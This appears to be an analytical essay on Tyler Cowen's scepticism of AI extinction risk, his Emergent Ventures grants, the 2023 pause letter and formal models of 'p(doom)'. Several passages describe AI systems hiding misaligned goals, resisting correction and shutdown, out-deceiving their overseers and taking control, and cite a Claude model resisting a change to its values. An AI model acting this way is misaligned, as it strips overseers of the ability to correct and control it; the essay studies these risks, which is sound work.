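# Tyler Cowen's scepticism of AI doom and its effect on Emergent Ventures

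## Cowen, his grant programme and the prediction he disputes

Tyler Cowen is an American economist at George Mason University in Virginia. He expects artificial intelligence to transform the world, but he rejects AI doom, the prediction that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Since 2018 he has run Emergent Ventures, a programme of small, fast grants to individuals, including some who work on AI. He makes the grant decisions himself, so his opinion about the future of AI could affect who receives funding. Whether it does is a separate question from whether his opinion is right.

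Most people know Cowen through his writing. He and his colleague Alex Tabarrok run Marginal Revolution, an economics blog where Cowen has posted nearly every day since 2003. He also hosts a podcast, Conversations with Tyler, and became a columnist for The Free Press in spring 2025. He told the cardiologist Eric Topol in the interview *Tyler Cowen* (2025) that he thought he had written 17 books. Emergent Ventures earned him a place on TIME magazine's first list of the hundred most influential people in philanthropy, according to George Mason University's *Cowen named to inaugural Time100 philanthropy list* (2025).

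### How Emergent Ventures chooses

Cowen opened the programme in September 2018 at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason that he now directs. The foundation of Peter Thiel, the technology investor, provided the first $1 million. In the launch post, Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures, a new project to help foment enlightenment* (2018), Cowen said he expected to have $4 million lined up soon. By May 2019 the total was above $4.25 million, by his own account in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen’s Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants* (2019), and the median grant was between $10,000 and $25,000.

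Two years later, George Mason University's *With Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen puts money where his mind is* (2021) gave much larger figures of $60 million and more than 200 projects. That sum may well include Fast Grants, an emergency offshoot that paid for Covid-19 research. Cowen told Topol that there had been slightly over 1,000 winners. In July 2026 he announced another batch, which he calls a cohort, on his blog, and Society Speaks reposted the announcement as *Emergent Ventures winners, 56th cohort* (2026). Some donors have set money aside for one region or subject in what is called a "tranche", and AI has one.

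Applicants write at most 1,500 words, and the form asks them to name a mainstream view that they absolutely agree with. Winners must submit a report of a page or two about a year later. Cowen explained in the Mercatus Center's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far* that the programme at first ran on only pen, paper and several piles of printed applications in his house.

Cowen kept the administration of Emergent Ventures thin on purpose. In *Philanthropy “Pop-Ups,” Risk-Taking, and the Value of Small Bets*, he argued that large foundations put several layers of staff between a proposal and the person who can approve it. Every layer can veto the proposal, and nobody builds a career by recommending strange ideas, so staff reject those ideas before they reach that person. He wanted only one person to be able to turn a proposal down. He also expected most of the projects he backed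 to fail.

The economist Jennifer Doleac sent a questionnaire to seven funders, including Cowen, for *Getting Funding for Your Research* (2021), published in CSWEP News, the newsletter of an American Economic Association committee. Five of the other six described formal calls for proposals. Asked who decides, Cowen answered, "I do, Tyler Cowen, as project director." He sends many proposals to reviewers who know the technical area better than he does. He does not advertise, "to avoid being inundated", and previous winners recommend projects to him almost every day. Rejected applicants get no feedback, though they may try again. At the launch he had promised to review every application personally. In 2025 he told TIME that he screened most of them, an understandable change given that the programme had a thousand winners.

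Cowen has promised to process applications promptly but has not said how long it takes. The only figures on timing come from a weak source, an anonymous and undated guide for applicants titled *emergent ventures*. It reports a reply within two to three weeks, then an interview of 10 to 15 minutes, often with a decision before the call ends. About one applicant in ten had succeeded as of May 2020, according to an interview Cowen gave to the podcaster Tim Ferriss, and *Tyler Cowen and the Lamplight Model of Talent Curation* repeats that rate at second hand.

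It is therefore easy to suspect that Cowen's opinions influence the grants, but hard to trace how. He decides without a committee, so a prejudice against a subject would directly affect which projects get funded. But he gives no reasons for refusals, and from the start he has turned down good proposals because they would find money elsewhere or because their field already had plenty of capital. Outsiders cannot tell whether he turned down a researcher on AI risk because of his scepticism or because the field was already well funded. His views probably also affect who applies. The programme does not advertise, so many applicants will be readers of his blog or friends of past winners, who have some idea of what he thinks.

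### The case for AI doom

The argument that Cowen disputes starts from capability. Companies are trying to build systems that plan and act better than people do, and no known law stops progress at the human level. A system's goals come from training, not from code that developers write line by line. Training rewards behaviour that looks right to the trainers, which a system might produce while aiming at something else. Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers and users intend, is on this view far from solved. Money, computing power and not getting switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal has reason to hide it, gather resources and resist correction. If the system is also cleverer than the people trying to correct it, they lose control and may not get a second try. The system need not be malicious. In the standard illustration,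 a machine given the task of making paper clips turns everything, including people, into paper clips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, has pressed the argument for two decades and thinks extinction is the likely result of building such systems with anything like present methods. Cowen answers him more often than any other proponent. Many researchers accept each step as possible but put the probability of extinction far lower than Yudkowsky does.

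### What Cowen expects from AI

Cowen disputes the prediction even though he considers AI highly capable. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, he declared on his blog that it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across the full range of mental tasks. "I know it when I see it," he wrote. "And I've seen it." When Topol asked him to expand, Cowen said that one of the original definitions of AGI was a system that beats most experts most of the time, and that o3 already beat him on questions in economics. He proposed a test in which someone writes 20 questions, a PhD and the model both answer them, and someone grades the results.

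That is a lower standard than being able to do the full range of mental tasks. The argument for doom concerns systems that pursue aims in the world over long periods, which an exam does not test. Still, because Cowen thinks AGI arrived in 2025, he cannot dismiss the danger as a problem for the distant future.

He wrote in the same post that AGI is "not much of a social event per se", because people will take a long time to learn to use it properly. His economic forecast follows from that. He told a conference in New York in May 2026 that "AI will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs, according to *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lawyers, consultants and finance partners stand to lose status, while people who take initiative, among them immigrants and workers in poor countries, stand to gain. He forecasts that growth in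 the United States will rise from about 2% a year to 2.5%, while some in Silicon Valley talk of 20% or 40%.

An extra half a percentage point of annual growth would double the economy in about 28 years instead of 35, and Cowen thinks it would be enough to bring the American public debt, now $39 trillion, to a manageable level. His reason for not predicting more is that government, higher education, health care and nonprofits make up 40 to 50% of output and will be very slow to adjust.

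The slow sectors alone do not explain Cowen's forecast, though. Even if they gained nothing from AI, the rest of the economy would have to speed up by only about one percentage point to produce his total, which is modest for a technology that he says already beats experts. He must therefore expect heavy friction in the fast half too. The video description of his talk, reprinted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), attributes the limit to "human bottlenecks" in general.

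A believer in AI doom could accept the whole forecast, because slow hospitals and universities limit how quickly AI raises output but may not limit what a system could do once its makers had lost control of it. When Topol asked Cowen about his own worries, Cowen said that perhaps the biggest concern is that "we're not sure what our biggest concern should be". He then named the falling status of intellectuals, at a time when other forces were already attacking elites.

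### Existential risk before 2023

Cowen came to this debate with considerable sympathy for the other side. His 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments* argues that the well-being of people in the far future counts as much as ours, and that society should therefore maximise sustainable economic growth as long as it respects human rights. Effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, often start from the same premise but come to focus on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In September 2018, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours asked Cowen why he worried about the rate of growth rather than about growth going to zero.

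Cowen said that the word "sustainable" already covers existential risk. Earlier drafts of his book had much more on the subject, but he spent years cutting it because other authors were writing about it. "I never repudiated any of the ideas," he added, and he endorsed most of what effective altruists had written on existential risk.

Cowen feared war, and put the chance that two countries would exchange nuclear weapons within 30 years at "easily" 5%. He thought extinction within a century was extremely unlikely, but saw at least a 10% chance that humanity would fall back into a much poorer and more violent state within a thousand years. He wished there were more good ways to reduce the nuclear risk, and said he would be keen to support them through Emergent Ventures. So when he founded the programme, he was willing to use it against existential risks he believed in.

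Cowen worried little about AI itself at the time. He described the successful systems as "very powerful cash registers", wonderful but not self-aware, and suspected that self-awareness might need biological material. He was much more worried about governments using AI for surveillance.

Cowen said that even if we thought it 70% likely that nuclear weapons would end the world unless everyone went back to living like hobbits, we could not get there without becoming brutal totalitarians, and the attempt might bring the war on sooner. "We can't just slam the brakes on the car," he said. He later made the same kind of argument against a pause, a deliberate halt to the development of more capable AI. On genetic engineering, however, he made an argument that his opponents could make about AI. He said people should be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried", because if our present path is tolerable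 and a change possibly bigger than nuclear weapons is coming, "probably we should be more worried than cheering".

By the end of 2022 Cowen was thinking much more about AI. On 15 December, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, he gave an online talk to philosophers at the University of St Andrews, which the university's ethics centre, CEPPA, had advertised in *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism* (2022). He first praised effective altruism for attracting more talented young people than anything else he knew of. He said he had learned this from Emergent Ventures, where the smartest grant winners kept turning out to have ties to the movement. He fully supported its work on malaria nets and pandemics, but not its extreme emphasis on existential risk.

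Cowen still ranked nuclear war above AGI, and he did not think that effective altruists had anything special to contribute on Ukraine or Taiwan. He also asked how long it would take for a small yearly risk to result in a disaster. If his 2018 figure of 5% every 30 years held steady, the chance of at least one nuclear exchange in a thousand years would be roughly 82%. Plans for trillions of descendants among the stars therefore looked to him like Pascal's wager, a bet on a minute chance of an enormous prize. That is a fair objection to arguments that rely on an astronomically large future, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's argument, which is about people now alive.

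Cowen conceded that there was a case for stopping all AI progress if somebody had a magic wand. But nobody has one and the United Nations is powerless, so in his view the real choice was whether the United States or China came first, and he wanted the United States to win. He had little hope for alignment, because even if it worked in 97% of cases, a phenomenal success, the remaining 3% could still reproduce and take over. He also suspected that people who obsess over alignment had so far made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about the ways it could do terrible things.

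The 97% argument is a strange one for a sceptic to make, because Yudkowsky could agree that if AI becomes powerful enough to destroy everything, technical safety work will not save us. In this talk, the two men differed over politics and the ranking of risks, but Cowen offered no reason to think that AI could not become so powerful.

In an interview with the magazine *The Point*, given before GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen said he had never been convinced that AI would rise up and destroy the world. AI does not interact with the physical world in a way that would let it, he said, and "It doesn't think." Both reasons were about the models of the day and could stop being true as models improved. Two years later he was calling o3 AGI. To remain sceptical of AI doom, he needed an argument that did not depend on AI being weak. He had already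 made one in a March 2023 essay, where he argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead.

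## The 2023 argument: the future cannot be foreseen and a pause is no refuge

Cowen published the essay, Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), on 27 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It reached well beyond his blog. The Free Press reprinted it in May, when the editor, Bari Weiss, called it the best essay she had read so far on the subject. Cowen did not number his premises, but they run roughly as follows:

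1. Nobody foresaw the long-run effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and nobody can foresee those of AI.
2. Every specific AI scenario is therefore unlikely, and people who argue about one for long enough talk themselves into an illusion of predictability.
3. Destruction is easier to describe than the workings of a good future, so long discussion drifts towards pessimism.
4. The calm that most living Americans have known, with their country dominant and technology changing slowly, is ending anyway.
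5. A pause would help China, and international cooperation is not available.
6. So America should go ahead, while people keep working on alignment.

Cowen called the attitude behind the first three radical agnosticism, "where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He wrote that existential risk from AI was "a distant possibility", but so was every other future that anyone might imagine. He saw no point in arguing with believers in AI doom on their own terms, because he thought they were wrong to try to forecast at all.

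### What people could have foreseen

Nobody who saw Gutenberg's first Bibles could have predicted the Wars of Religion or Mao's Little Red Book, and Cowen thinks anyone redoing world history would still take the printing press "in a heartbeat". He allows that people can predict the short term, "albeit imperfectly".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered the essay almost line by line within days. He thought an early human could have predicted in outline that fire would lead people to harness more and more of nature, spread across the Earth and destroy much of what other animals depend on. In the Greek myth of Prometheus, as Mowshowitz learned it, the gods keep fire from humans because they fear that kind of result. He forecast, in equally little detail, that if people build things that are cleverer and faster than humans, can copy themselves and pursue goals, those things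 will end up in control.

Mowshowitz is right that someone can be ignorant of the details and still know something about the outline, though he has the benefit of hindsight about fire, and plenty of sweeping forecasts have failed. How much we can foresee also depends on what we are predicting. Nobody in 1800 could have said what coal would do to politics, but an engineer can look at a reactor design and say that it may melt down. Cowen's examples are all about how a society absorbs an invention. The claim that a capable system will resist correction is about how a machine behaves, which is closer to the engineer's question. "I don't know" is therefore a good answer about what AI will do to religion or the state, but a weaker one about whether AI will do what its makers intend.

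Mowshowitz also objected to comparing AI with the printing press. A press multiplies what people such as Lenin write. An AI system that can choose and pursue its own means is more than a tool, so the good record of earlier tools may not apply to it. He accepted Cowen's optimism for GPT-4 and for nearly every earlier invention.

### From "uncertain" to "unlikely"

The step from the first premise to the second has drawn the most criticism. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander named it the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the reasoning that nobody has any idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. He gave the example of astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. We would know nothing about the crew's intentions, and nobody would find that reassuring.

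Alexander could not work out the best version of Cowen's argument, so he tried several. Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions almost never kill everyone, and that we should keep to that base rate until somebody gives us strong reasons not to. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture. But one could just as well count the times that a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which gives a rate near 100%. The second comparison is poor, since no earlier species built its successor and some evolved into it. Cowen's is flawed too, because nobody would be around to record an invention that had killed everyone. The base rate depends on which comparison one chooses, and Cowen gave no argument for his choice.

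Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander replied that you can make any outcome look improbable by listing enough alternatives to it. The aliens might be missionaries or scientists, or they might want uranium, and you could keep adding possibilities until the chance that they kill us seemed to fall below half a percent, even though nothing about the ship had changed.

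Cowen could be right that every specific scenario in which AI kills everyone is unlikely, but that doesn't determine the total risk. If there are fifty such scenarios, no two of which can both happen, and each has a 1% chance, the chance of extinction is 50%. If each has a 0.1% chance instead, the total is 5%.

Alexander put his own estimate at 33% and complained that Cowen would not give one. (Cowen later asked the other side, in turn, for a formal model.) But Alexander made a similar mistake near the end of his post. He said that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but pure ignorance doesn't support that number any more than it supports a low one. If there are three possible outcomes and I know nothing about any of them, his rule gives me probabilities that add up to 150%.

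Cowen's essay makes a better argument in the form of a joke. He warned readers against the "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories" that somebody first discussed years ago on LessWrong, a forum where much of the case for AI doom developed. Long chains of reasoning are fragile. If an argument needs nine independent steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all nine are right is only 39%. At 80% a step, it is 13%. Someone who finds each step convincing can easily be too sure of the conclusion. But a 13% chance of extinction would still be appalling, and if one argument for doom fails, another may lead to the same conclusion.

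Mowshowitz denies that his case depends on a long chain of reasoning. He thinks that most futures with very powerful AI go badly by human standards, and that the good ones need many things to go right. This seems to me the real disagreement about probability, and radical agnosticism cannot settle it. Mowshowitz tried to turn agnosticism against Cowen by pointing out that most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing that people value. That argument proves too much, because nobody draws the future at random from those arrangements, and developers at least try to build systems that people want.

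### The case for distrusting long arguments

One of Cowen's defenders made a more careful case for his stance, drawing on David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Hume held that we learn what causes what from experience, and cannot work it out by reasoning alone. We have no experience of machines far cleverer than people, so even a neat argument about what they would do is weaker evidence than its proponents suppose. History gives another reason for caution, since small matters of context have often upset the plans of clever people. On this view, researchers should study how actual systems fail, and everyone should treat their forecasts as tentative.

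This is good advice, but it counts as much against confidence in safety as against Yudkowsky's confidence that extinction is the likely result. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that future evidence will justify a 5% estimate of extinction, their estimate today must be at least 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. A Humean who expects to learn a lot from experience therefore can't start out nearly certain that the news will be good. This defence also requires giving up Cowen's inference, because it concludes that people should widen their range of estimates, and a wider range may well include alarming ones.

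Cowen's premise that destruction is easier to imagine than creation is more convincing, as a warning about psychology. Anyone can imagine an explosion, but nobody in 1900 could have explained how a modern economy would work, so people who reason about the future from scratch will probably be too pessimistic. Mowshowitz answered that he almost never hears anyone in his camp reason that way. That may be true, but people are not always the best judges of their own biases. However, Cowen himself says that destruction is also easier to carry out than creation, and if so, some of the pessimism is accurate.

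### Whether to board the plane

Cowen expected to be asked whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground was not an option. He thought American dominance was under strain and might not last, depending on what happened in Ukraine and Taiwan, and that AI was about to end the long period without radical technological change. Since upheaval was coming whatever anyone did, he argued, people should at least "get something for our trouble". He thought AI might bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership.

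Cowen's point is a good one against anyone who imagines that a pause would bring back 1995. Mowshowitz doubted that the earlier period had been so calm, given the internet and Covid, but he agreed that there was no going back to it. He still opposed going ahead now. If advanced AI has to come eventually, he would rather use the time beforehand to make it safer. Cowen showed that waiting has drawbacks, but to justify "take the plunge" he would have to compare them with the risk of catastrophe, which he had ruled out estimating.

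Only two claims of radical agnosticism hold up, that detailed long-run forecasts deserve little trust and that long arguments deserve suspicion. These are reasons to doubt a confident prediction of AI doom, but they do not make doom improbable. The case for going ahead therefore has to rest on what would happen if America stopped.

Cowen's last premise allows for more safety work than his tone suggests. He said he was "still for" constructive work on alignment, as with any other technology, and mentioned that he had funded some through Emergent Ventures. Many people who worry about existential risk would agree with him on that, but disagree about whether the work can keep up with AI development if nobody slows down.

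### The pause letter

Within days, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little.

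Cowen replied the same week in Marginal Revolution's *The permanent pause?* (2023). He asked whether the signatories had thought at all about political economy or hostile foreign powers, and cited the Washington saying that nothing is "so permanent as the temporary". He also doubted that anyone could stop AI progress while continuing to improve safety testing. He took the lack of practical recommendations as evidence that the signatories were not very good at predicting the future.

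Cowen (2023) expanded on this in a Bloomberg column on 3 April, *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*. He argued that a slowdown would politicise AI, damage national security and perhaps drive talent out of some of America's most innovative companies, while achieving very little. He asked what proof would ever be enough for work to resume. In the extract he posted on Marginal Revolution as *The game theory of an AI pause* (2023), he added that allies such as Israel and Japan might respond by building their own models, which would spread the technology to more countries. A small company with a promising experiment might lose its chance, even if it had the best alignment methods.

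The worry about small companies is mostly misplaced, because the letter exempted anything less powerful than GPT-4. Mowshowitz reckoned that at most four organisations could train anything bigger within six months. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), he conceded that the pause would do little in itself, but he wanted it as practice, so that labs would have some experience of cooperating by the time they badly needed to. He thought it unfair to demand a theory of political economy from a letter of under two pages, and he pointed out that a voluntary agreement between companies was not a government programme.

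On that last point Cowen had the stronger argument, because anyone proposing a pause needs to say what would end it, and the letter did not do so clearly. The letter said that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not agree quickly. It also said that powerful systems should be developed only once there was confidence that their effects would be positive, which is a very high bar. Mowshowitz himself worried that this came close to a ban in practice, and he quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who asked when anyone would ever know that it was safe to resume.

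Cowen's claims that a pause would achieve nothing and that it would never end are consistent if the pause binds only Americans. Politicians could keep it going for years while developers elsewhere carried on.

By August 2026 Cowen doubted that anything could halt AI. A friend had asked what could stop or significantly slow it, and he told readers of The Free Press that his answer was "Not much." Situational Awareness, an AI-oriented hedge fund, had just lost $35 billion in two weeks, but this did not worry him much. He expected the foundations of AI to outlast a bust, even if one or more of the big AI companies went bankrupt, just as Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. The comparison is reasonable for crashes, but it has little bearing on a law or treaty against large training runs, which would target the foundations themselves.

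### Would China stop too?

Much of Cowen's case against a pause rests on China, as it had in his talk at St Andrews. In the 2023 essay he asked why Americans should wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he again saw no hope of an international agreement. He returned to the theme in February 2026, saying on *AI With a Western Soul*, an episode of the podcast The Long Game, that the smartest AIs are "very western" and that this is arguably the biggest soft power win in history. His column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* appeared the next month under the line that governments may be tempted to put the brakes on AI but "our enemies won't".

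If America alone stopped for long enough, China would presumably gain ground. How much would depend on the length of the pause and on how far Chinese labs could get without American models to imitate. Mowshowitz doubted in 2023 that they could get far. He also gave an example that Cowen's argument doesn't address, stressing that he did not endorse the numbers in it. If there were a 50% chance that everyone dies if America builds AGI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it first, Cowen would be right to oppose a pause by America alone but wrong to be calm about the risk. The race with China is a reason to go ahead despite the risk, but it isn't evidence of how big the risk is.

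Cowen's claim about cooperation has held up less well. As late as June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign of an AI arms control agreement" in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. In September, after a summit, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with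 AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

So some form of cooperation is now under discussion. But neither government has announced a limit on training or a way to check the other's compliance, and a mutual pause would need both. Talks of this kind can lead to more. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed their first limits on strategic missiles in 1972, though nine years is a very long time in AI. For now, Cowen is still right that a pause both countries would observe is not available. But he was wrong to treat that as permanent, and it is a little awkward that a radical agnostic relied so heavily on a geopolitical forecast.

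### Preparing without pausing

In July 2026 Cowen signed an open letter, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Four economists, including Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, organised the letter and released it with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories say that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that it could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and much faster. They see a risk of job displacement and an opportunity to raise living standards. They want people to study the economics now and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing humans.

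The economists' statement mentions neither extinction nor a pause. The preparations it calls for would go on while developers kept training more capable systems, so that institutions are readier for the results. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Cowen can sign the economists' statement and keep opposing the institute's without contradicting himself.

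His signature is harder to reconcile with his criticism that the 2023 letter lacked concrete recommendations. The economist Noah Smith made much the same complaint about the new statement in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, since the signatories do not say which actions they want. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution sounded closer to Cowen's 2023 position than Cowen himself now did. He asked on X how policymakers could steer a technology "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had tried it with the steam engine. On a Cato Institute podcast, he argued for dealing with harms as they appear, as people did with early aeroplanes.

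Several of the statement's backers draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", which is close to what Alexander told Cowen about the starship. By signing, Cowen accepted that people can have good reason to prepare for a change whose course they can't predict, at least for jobs and institutions, but he did not accept that AI might kill everyone.

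One can prepare with very little foresight. Andrew McAfee of MIT declined to sign the letter, and in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026) he proposed wording that left out steering and called for the capabilities "to respond quickly and effectively" to whatever AI brings. That would suit a radical agnostic better than the text Cowen signed. The word "guardrails" could cover much more. Ryan Bourne, who hosted Cochrane on the Cato podcast, said that at least two signatories favour making companies convince a regulator that a frontier model is safe before they release it. A slow regulator could turn that requirement into a pause on releases, one model at a time, and we cannot tell from Cowen's signature whether he would accept it.

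## The evidence Cowen asks for: a model and a bet

Despite his radical agnosticism, Cowen has told believers in AI doom what evidence he wants to see. In 2023 he asked for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and since 2024 he has asked them to bet on it in the stock market.

### A model of the end of the world

Cowen made the first request, for a model, in May 2023 on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. He had asked many well-informed people for "any actual mathematical model" of how the disaster would happen, and as far as he could tell, 20 years of serious discussion had not produced one. There are many models of COVID and climate change, and people can judge their assumptions and test them against data. According to the episode description in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also thought the worriers were too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen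 the state over a risk that is "far from certain".

By "model" Cowen could mean a formal argument with a probability on each step, a set of equations with stated assumptions, or equations that somebody has tested on data. A formal argument already existed when he spoke. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had written *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in which he made six claims about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

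1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build versions that don't seek power than versions that would, but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
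5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that he had not defined the claims precisely enough for a prediction market. He shared some of Cowen's unease, because the story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", but he thought people could do better than "brute agnosticism".

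Writing the argument down like this lets a critic change one number and see how the result changes. Someone who thinks companies can already build the systems in step 1 can replace 65% with 100%, keep the other numbers, and get about 8%. But the result still comes from multiplying one man's judgements.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones also presented formal models in a lecture that same month (Markus' Academy, *The A.I. Dilemma*, 2023) and published them in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, a society chooses how many years to use AI before stopping. AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). Jones starts from a value of six, which rises as people get richer and have more to lose. If the benefit of extra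 consumption fades slowly (logarithmic utility), society should use AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and there has been a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit fades faster (a risk aversion of 2), society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

Jones's mathematical model is about AI and extinction, but it doesn't show how extinction would happen. Jones assumes the 1% figure rather than deriving it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes the work as "back-of-the-envelope math" for weighing trade-offs.

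Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come closer to what Cowen asked for, since they set out the routes to disaster. They use four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals are misaligned (p₃), and that an AI with good goals at the start cannot correct them later (p₄). Then:

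p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

One of their illustrations, labelled "Radically Agnostic", sets all four probabilities at 50%. That gives 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%, which is too high to call a "distant possibility", as Cowen's essay does. But Cowen need not accept that figure, because it depends on the number of steps in the model. Putting 50% on each of Carlsmith's six steps gives 1.6%. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk a benevolent planner would accept, and offer no forecast of their own. If AI raises growth to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%, the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction with logarithmic utility, but only 0.28% with a risk aversion of 1.5. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but their table has a probability of 0.0028.) Readers who agree entirely about AI could therefore disagree about whether to build it because they differ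 in risk aversion.

Someone who took up Cowen's challenge also built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. Its maker thought it too simple to be strong evidence and reported that Cowen also found it cool but not actual evidence. That is fair, because the collapse depends on the maker's assumptions about deception.

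Researchers can give Cowen an argument or equations for AI doom, but they can't test the equations against the outcome itself. Epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to learn from and new case counts every day. AI doom, as Growiec and Prettner write, has "no historical precedents or even close analogies", and if it happened, nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

Climate science is a more useful comparison, because modellers there also predict conditions that no society has experienced. They can still measure how carbon dioxide traps heat and check their models against past temperatures. Researchers can test parts of the AI argument in the same way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, for example that some systems will know whether they are in training and that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power.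 Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment in which one of Anthropic's Claude models resisted a change to its values. Such experiments can show how systems behave, but they reveal little about whether a system that did $1 trillion of damage could go on to defeat everyone.

Cowen did not meet this standard himself in 2018, when he estimated the risk of nuclear war without offering a model. It's reasonable to ask believers in AI doom to state their assumptions, and to be less confident where they have no data. But if a model must have been tested against the outcome it predicts, no model of an unprecedented danger could qualify. Even if one did, a radical agnostic would have little reason to trust its long-run forecast.

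### Shorting the market

A bet would at least show whether the worriers believe their own forecasts. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), Cowen complained that effective altruists master all kinds of subjects but that he had never met one who understood finance equally well. When he asked whether they had thought about shorting the market (holding a position that gains when share prices fall), he got ten answers he considered plainly wrong.

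Some people told him they didn't want to gamble, didn't know how to short, or weren't buying shares anyway. Some asked whether the stock market had predicted Hitler. Others said their friends had already made a lot of money on Nvidia, the maker of AI chips, or that they could earn more by holding it. The rest said they didn't know when the world would end, couldn't collect if it ended suddenly, would have no use for the money, or thought things would be great if it didn't end.

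Cowen answered the worry about gambling by saying that a short position is a hedge for someone who expects AI doom. He left the other nine worries as an exercise, with help from AI if needed. He also said that market prices gave "zero support" to the predictions of doom.

Cowen made the challenge more specific in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. He said worriers should keep most of their money in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay the holder if a share or index falls below a set price before a set date. He recommends puts with a set price far below today's, which are cheap and pay only after a severe fall. He thinks that many or most of the bad scenarios have "intermediate points of great worry and catastrophe", when holders could cash in well before everyone died. If the trouble never comes, they can regard the money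 as spent on mistaken insurance.

Suppose a worrier spends $10,000 a year on these puts and they return 20 times their cost in a crash. The multiple of 20 is illustrative, and the real one would depend on the price of the puts and the depth of the crash.

| What happens that year | The puts pay | The worrier's position |
|---|---|---|
| AI boom | Nothing | Loses $10,000, but owns shares that have risen |
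| Visible crisis | $200,000 | Has cash when shares have crashed |
| Sudden extinction | Nothing | Dead |

The worrier breaks even on average if the yearly chance of a visible crisis is 5%, because 5% of $200,000 is $10,000. A steady 5% a year means a 40% chance of at least one crisis within ten years, which is a strong view. At 2% a year, the puts return an average of only $4,000 for every $10,000 spent.

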